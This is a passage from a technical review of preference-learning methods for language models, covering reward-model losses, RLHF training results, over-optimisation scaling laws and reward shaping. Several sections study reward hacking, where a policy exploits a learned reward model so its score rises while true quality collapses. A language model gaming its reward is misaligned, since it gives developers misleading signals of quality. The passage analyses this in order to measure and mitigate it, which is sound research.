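Distillation sets the target for h to Δ/β, which is the change that the KL-penalised optimum requires. The reward model can be trained with Bradley-Terry or gap regression, and that choice determines what the gaps learned by the language model mean. Distillation also avoids the infinite target that DPO has for a pair with a single label, because the reward model pools evidence from similar pairs and so predicts a finite Δ.

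REBEL works in rounds. In each round the current language model generates two answers, a reward model scores them, and training minimises

(h_t/η − Δ)²,

where h_t measures the change from the model at the start of the round and η sets the step size. The target for h_t is ηΔ. With η = 0.1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 1.22 in one round. If every round fitted its targets perfectly and the rewards stayed the same, 20 rounds would multiply them by 54.6, the result of a KL penalty with β = 0.5.

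*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) returns to the logistic loss and converts a quality gap g into a target probability, σ(γg). The constant γ controls how quickly the target probability rises with the gap. In the paper's example, the lines of a poem should begin with A, B and C. A poem with a quality score of 10 is compared with one that misses the pattern and scores 1, and with a plain one that follows the pattern and scores 7. The target probability for preferring the higher-scoring poem is 0.95 in the first comparison and 0.7 in the second.

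MMPO can train a reward model, where the target for Δ is γg, or a language model, where the target for h is γg/β. It is a soft-label method in which the target gap grows in proportion to the label, so equal steps in quality stay equal in log-odds. Kim and colleagues calculated the gaps by subtracting GPT-4's ratings of the answers in one dataset and readers' net votes on Reddit replies in another. Votes reflect popularity as well as quality, and they also depend on how many people saw the discussion. Kim and colleagues chose γ by accuracy on validation pairs, which tests the order of the answers and only indirectly the size of the gaps.

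| Method | Loss | Target for h |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | Log-odds of the preference, divided by β |
| IPO | Squared | Vote margin, divided by 2β |
| Reward-difference distillation | Squared | Reward model's gap, divided by β |
| REBEL | Squared | Reward model's gap times η, in each round |
| MMPO | Logistic | Labelled gap times γ/β |

None of these losses divides by a group's standard deviation, so they don't correct the scale of the predicted gaps. If a reward model doubles its gaps on programming questions because annotators agree more about code, distillation and REBEL double the intended change in log-odds on those questions. GRPO's advantages stay the same because it does divide by the standard deviation.

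## Reinforcement learning results and published training recipes

A reward model is useful only if the language model trained with it improves. Few published experiments test this, and those that do usually change several things besides the reward model's loss.

### Language models trained on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues used their data and best reward model to train further versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Three runs used DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs, each with a different version of the Bradley-Terry loss (plain, margin or scaled). Two used reinforcement learning, one with PPO and the other with REINFORCE using a leave-one-out baseline.

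The evaluation used three benchmarks, with versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. MT Bench scores answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Arena Hard gives a win rate against an older GPT-4 on 500 difficult user prompts.

| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
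| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| DPO, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The REINFORCE model had the highest Arena Hard score of any model on 1 October 2024. Its answers were 27% longer than the starting model's, but it also scored 13.8 points higher than the PPO model on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed.

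The PPO and REINFORCE runs used the same reward model, the scaled Bradley-Terry model with weight extrapolation. The 26-point difference on Arena Hard therefore comes from the algorithms and their settings, and is not evidence about which way of training a reward model is better. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's value network, which can be biased and unstable. REINFORCE also generated four times as many answers per training step as PPO.

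The three DPO runs compare the losses more directly, because they share a starting model and a dataset and otherwise differ mainly in the KL coefficient, which the researchers tuned for each run. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss did best and that this shows the value of modelling preference strength, but preference strength made no measurable difference to these language models. The three Arena Hard scores are within 0.3 points of each other, with 95% intervals of nearly 3 points either way, and the AlpacaEval scores are within half a standard error. The scaled loss is visibly ahead only on MT Bench, which the researchers also used to choose checkpoints.

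An ablation in the same paper replaces the reward model for PPO and, separately, the preference data for DPO.

| Training | Source of the signal | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scaled Bradley-Terry reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| PPO | Rating-regression reward model | 38.2 | 49.3 |
| DPO, plain | Preferences between the two answers | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, plain | Preferences derived from separate ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |

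The reward models in the PPO rows differ in much more than their loss, so the apparent advantage of Bradley-Terry training may not come from the loss. The rating-regression model is older and built on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, and it scores 88.8 on RewardBench, against 94.1 for the scaled Bradley-Terry model. It was trained only on ratings, whereas the scaled model started as a rating-regression model and was then trained on grades as well. The scaled model's run also included a second round of PPO, while a second round did not help the rating-regression run.

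The DPO rows are a cleaner test, but they compare labels rather than losses. Training on direct preferences scored 5.1 points higher on Arena Hard and 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval than training on preferences derived from ratings, and both differences are outside the benchmarks' margin of error. Plain DPO uses only the direction of each preference, so the derived labels must have been worse at identifying the better answer or must have covered fewer useful pairs. Gap labels computed by subtracting ratings would have the same weakness.

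### Pairwise-RL against standard PPO

Xu and colleagues tested Pairwise-RL on an in-house model with 70 billion parameters. The method rewards an answer according to its predicted probability of beating a reference answer. It scored 52.3 on their internal tests, compared with 50.9 for standard PPO with a reward model that scores each answer alone. The largest gains were in language-processing tasks (48.2 against 45.2) and long texts (73.1 against 70.6), while scores in science and mathematics were slightly lower than the baseline's.

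On eight public benchmarks, Pairwise-RL did better on six:

| Benchmark | Standard PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning from new rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
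| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 |

The average gain is about one point, and the scores are reported without margins of error. Pairwise-RL also makes three changes at once, any of which could have caused the gain: a comparator replaces the separate scores, a sigmoid bounds the reward, and each prompt gets a reference answer.

Xu and colleagues used gap regression in one of their smaller experiments. PPO needs a value network, and in one variant that network learned from a reward model fitted by squared error to the comparator's output. In five of six categories, this variant scored 2.3 to 3.1 points lower than one whose value network could read the reference answer. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the fitting, because a model that sees one answer at a time cannot reproduce a judgement that depends on seeing both. The mismatch in the labels for identical answers,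 described in the previous section, may have added to the error. The gap-trained model never rewarded the language model directly, and the experiment included no Bradley-Terry version for comparison.

The choice of reference answer had effects of a similar size. Xu and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and used an ordinary reward model to pick one as the reference.

| Reference answer | Overall score |
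|---|---|
| A single answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Using the worst of five answers as the reference worked better than using a single answer, which is surprising if only the reference's quality matters. Xu and colleagues explain that a single answer is good on some prompts and poor on others, so the same win probability corresponds to different levels of quality. They attribute the decline after 30 answers to the reward model that picks the reference, because its highest scores become less trustworthy as it chooses among more answers.

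### When the score rises and quality falls

That decline is a mild case of over-optimisation, in which a learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human judgements at every step. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and labelled 100,000 pairs with it. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

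They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero, and further optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the reward there. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

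Larger reward models and more labelled pairs both improved the true reward. Four passes over the same pairs gave no improvement over one pass, while four times as many pairs helped a lot. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that training ended at a lower divergence but the true reward at a given divergence was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to their settings.

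Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that a rise of 1 in the score then brings an expected rise in quality of

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality and the reward model's noise have equal variance, half of each gain in the score is a real gain in quality. That fraction can be small but never negative, so quality would keep rising slowly. A fall in quality would need another cause, such as a type of answer that the reward model consistently overrates. Strength labels could reduce the noise, but that alone would not remove such errors.

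Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how far it is worth moving the language model for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of those answers relevant. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain in average quality is at most

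σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data support training to a KL divergence of roughly log(pM). Training that stops well short of this wastes information, while training well past it risks over-optimisation. Returns to data diminish quickly, so if p stays fixed and is not tiny, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about a fifth.

Aouad and colleagues assume win/loss labels, but their proof of this limit requires only that labels depend on the compared answers and on independent noise, so the limit also applies to graded labels. More detailed labels could still bring a developer closer to the limit. With M win/loss comparisons, the paper's method can order about √(2M) answers by comparing every possible pair. With exact numeric gaps, M comparisons could link M + 1 answers in a chain and determine all their relative scores. For very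 large M, this raises the guaranteed gain by at most about 41% (a factor of √2). Human grades are noisy and capped, so the real advantage would be smaller.

The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to define the true reward, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The square-root-of-log formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. They optimised by best-of-n sampling and by directly reweighting sampled answers, so the experiments do not test the instabilities of PPO.

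### Bounded rewards and bounded labels

Other work tries to limit over-optimisation by changing the reward instead of stopping earlier. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to do this (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*). Their method, PAR (preference as reward), passes the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score through a sigmoid, as Pairwise-RL does with separate scores. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over a public dataset, and another language model judged the results against those of the model before reinforcement learning.

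| Reward given to PPO | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log of a sigmoid, relative to good reference answers | 47.6% | 4.82 |
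| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With raw scores, the learned reward kept rising while the language model became useless. PAR prevented this, and rescaling by the minimum and maximum worked nearly as well. Clipping failed even though it limits the reward, perhaps because the clipping window moves up as the average score rises.

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. The success of min-max rescaling complicates this conclusion, because at any moment the rescaling is linear and does not level off. It does make the rewards small, because it divides them by the range of scores seen so far. With a fixed KL coefficient, smaller rewards have the same effect as a stronger penalty, and Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Some of the protection may therefore come from scale alone.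 Their comparison does not include a run with raw scores divided by a constant, which would help separate the effect of scale from that of the reward's shape.

A sigmoid shrinks large score gains relative to small ones, which rescaling cannot do. Suppose a real improvement raises a score from 0 to 1, and a trick that fools the reward model raises it from 0 to 10. If every score is divided by a constant, the trick still gains ten times as much as the improvement. After a sigmoid with the reference at 0, the improvement adds 0.23 to the reward and the trick adds 0.50, about twice as much.

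The trick still earns a higher reward, however, so the optimum under a KL penalty still favours it. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, even rewards between 0 and 1 allow the optimal language model to change the odds between two answers by a factor of up to e^200. The bound therefore places no practical limit on the optimal model, so its benefit must come from its effect during training. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' report that PAR had little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint, and that its main advantage was to keep the language model good for longer, which made it less important when training stopped.

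They think the benefit arises largely because PPO's value network has trouble learning to predict very large rewards. On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but not for Qwen3-4B, where PAR made little difference. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no value network. This may also be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly undoes the flattening.

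Gap regression bounds the labels, which is a weaker safeguard than bounding the reward. If grades stop at 3, no training pair has a target gap above 3, and squared error penalises predicted gaps that are too wide. But the output layer is linear and can produce any number for an unfamiliar answer. Over-optimisation drives the language model towards such answers, so the limit may fail in the cases where a developer needs it.

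Bounded labels keep scores in a narrow range on ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues report that their rating-regression models mostly score answers within the training labels' range of 0 to 4, while their best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7. The narrower range would make PPO's value network easier to train. With a fixed KL coefficient, it would also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward, so gap regression could look better in a comparison only because its scores have a smaller scale.

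Fu and colleagues tested one change to the reward model's own training, an added squared (ℓ2) penalty. The language model trained on that reward model collapsed as badly as the one trained on raw scores from the ordinary reward model. A milder loss therefore does not guarantee a safer reward, but this experiment did not test squared error on the gap.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

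Flattening the rewards can also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model is likely to give to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such answers:

reward variance = ½ × average of Δ².

A two-answer example shows why it matters. Suppose the language model writes A with probability p and B otherwise, and A's score is higher by Δ. The average reward then rises with the log-odds of A at the rate

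p(1 − p)Δ,

and the reward variance is p(1 − p)Δ². With p = 0.5 and a gap of 2, the rate is 0.5 and the variance 1. With a gap of 0.2, the rate is 0.05 and the variance 0.01. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but training starts ten times more slowly with the second.

Razin and colleagues prove that for any reward, the time needed to raise its average by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

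(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Accuracy does not appear in this bound. They also prove, for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each answer, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward model gives a high score to a single excellent answer and misorders nearly everything else.

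To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with leave-one-out REINFORCE and treated another reward model's scores as the true rewards. They used Bradley-Terry training for five reward models, each on a different mixture of on-policy pairs from Pythia itself and pairs from other language models. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking of all answers but compressed the differences between their scores. The researchers first put all the rewards on the same scale, because multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c² without changing the information in the scores.

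| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True standard itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with scores squeezed close together raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the other models' answers. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because there were only six reward models and the researchers built one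 of them to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. In longer training with the learned reward models, true reward also plateaued earlier and sometimes fell. Pukdee and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies that found high-variance rewards more effective for training, and add that a reward with large margins is easier to learn from comparisons.

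All five learned reward models used the same Bradley-Terry loss, but the choice of training pairs alone doubled the reward variance. A developer comparing gap regression with Bradley-Terry training would therefore need to train both on the same pairs and measure variance on the language model's own answers. Gap regression usually produces smaller raw scores, but rescaling removes that difference. After rescaling, Bradley-Terry training still produces its widest gaps where annotators agree, and gap regression where they report strong preferences. Learning is faster on prompts with wider gaps, though GRPO would remove much of this difference between prompts.

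Two reward models with equal scores on a ranking benchmark such as RewardBench can train a language model at very different speeds, because reinforcement learning uses the distances between rewards as well as their order. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### What developers have published

The published recipes use preference strength in different ways, and Meta and Nvidia have each changed their method at least once.

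| Model or report | Year | Training of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | Bradley-Terry with a margin for stronger preferences |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | Bradley-Terry without the margin |
| Apple's foundation models | 2024 | Bradley-Terry with soft labels set by the grade |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 2024 | Rating regression |
| Nvidia, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 2024 | Rating regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry |
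| ByteDance, Pairwise-RL | 2025 | Comparator trained on win/loss labels |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | Comparator that states two scores and a grade |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2026 | The same kind of comparator, applied to every pair |

Meta said it dropped the margin because the margin's benefit shrank as the preference dataset grew. One possible explanation is that, with enough pairs, a network can learn which kinds of answer reliably win even without labels for preference strength. This is an inference, and it applies more to ranking answers than to predicting the size of the quality gaps between them.

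Wang and colleagues explain Nvidia's choices. They recommend rating regression for filtering training data because its scores have a fixed meaning (4 is a perfectly helpful answer), so a developer can discard everything below a threshold. For reinforcement learning, they recommend Bradley-Terry training because it gave their highest accuracy, with rating regression a close second. They base this advice on RewardBench results rather than a comparison of the language models produced with each kind of reward model. Their most accurate model was also trained with rating regression before Bradley-Terry training.

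Comparators had the lowest accuracy in that paper. They were also slow, since writing a justification can take hundreds of tokens, while scoring an answer takes about as much computation as generating one token. In later reports, Nvidia nevertheless adopts comparators that reason before they score. Reinforcement learning on the annotators' numbers probably made them worth the extra computation, but Nvidia introduced it along with newer base models and data, so the published results do not isolate its effect.

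Xu and colleagues at ByteDance say they developed Pairwise-RL to address calibration, since the same score difference can mean different things on different prompts. Their results support the method as a whole, but do not specifically show that better calibration explains its success.
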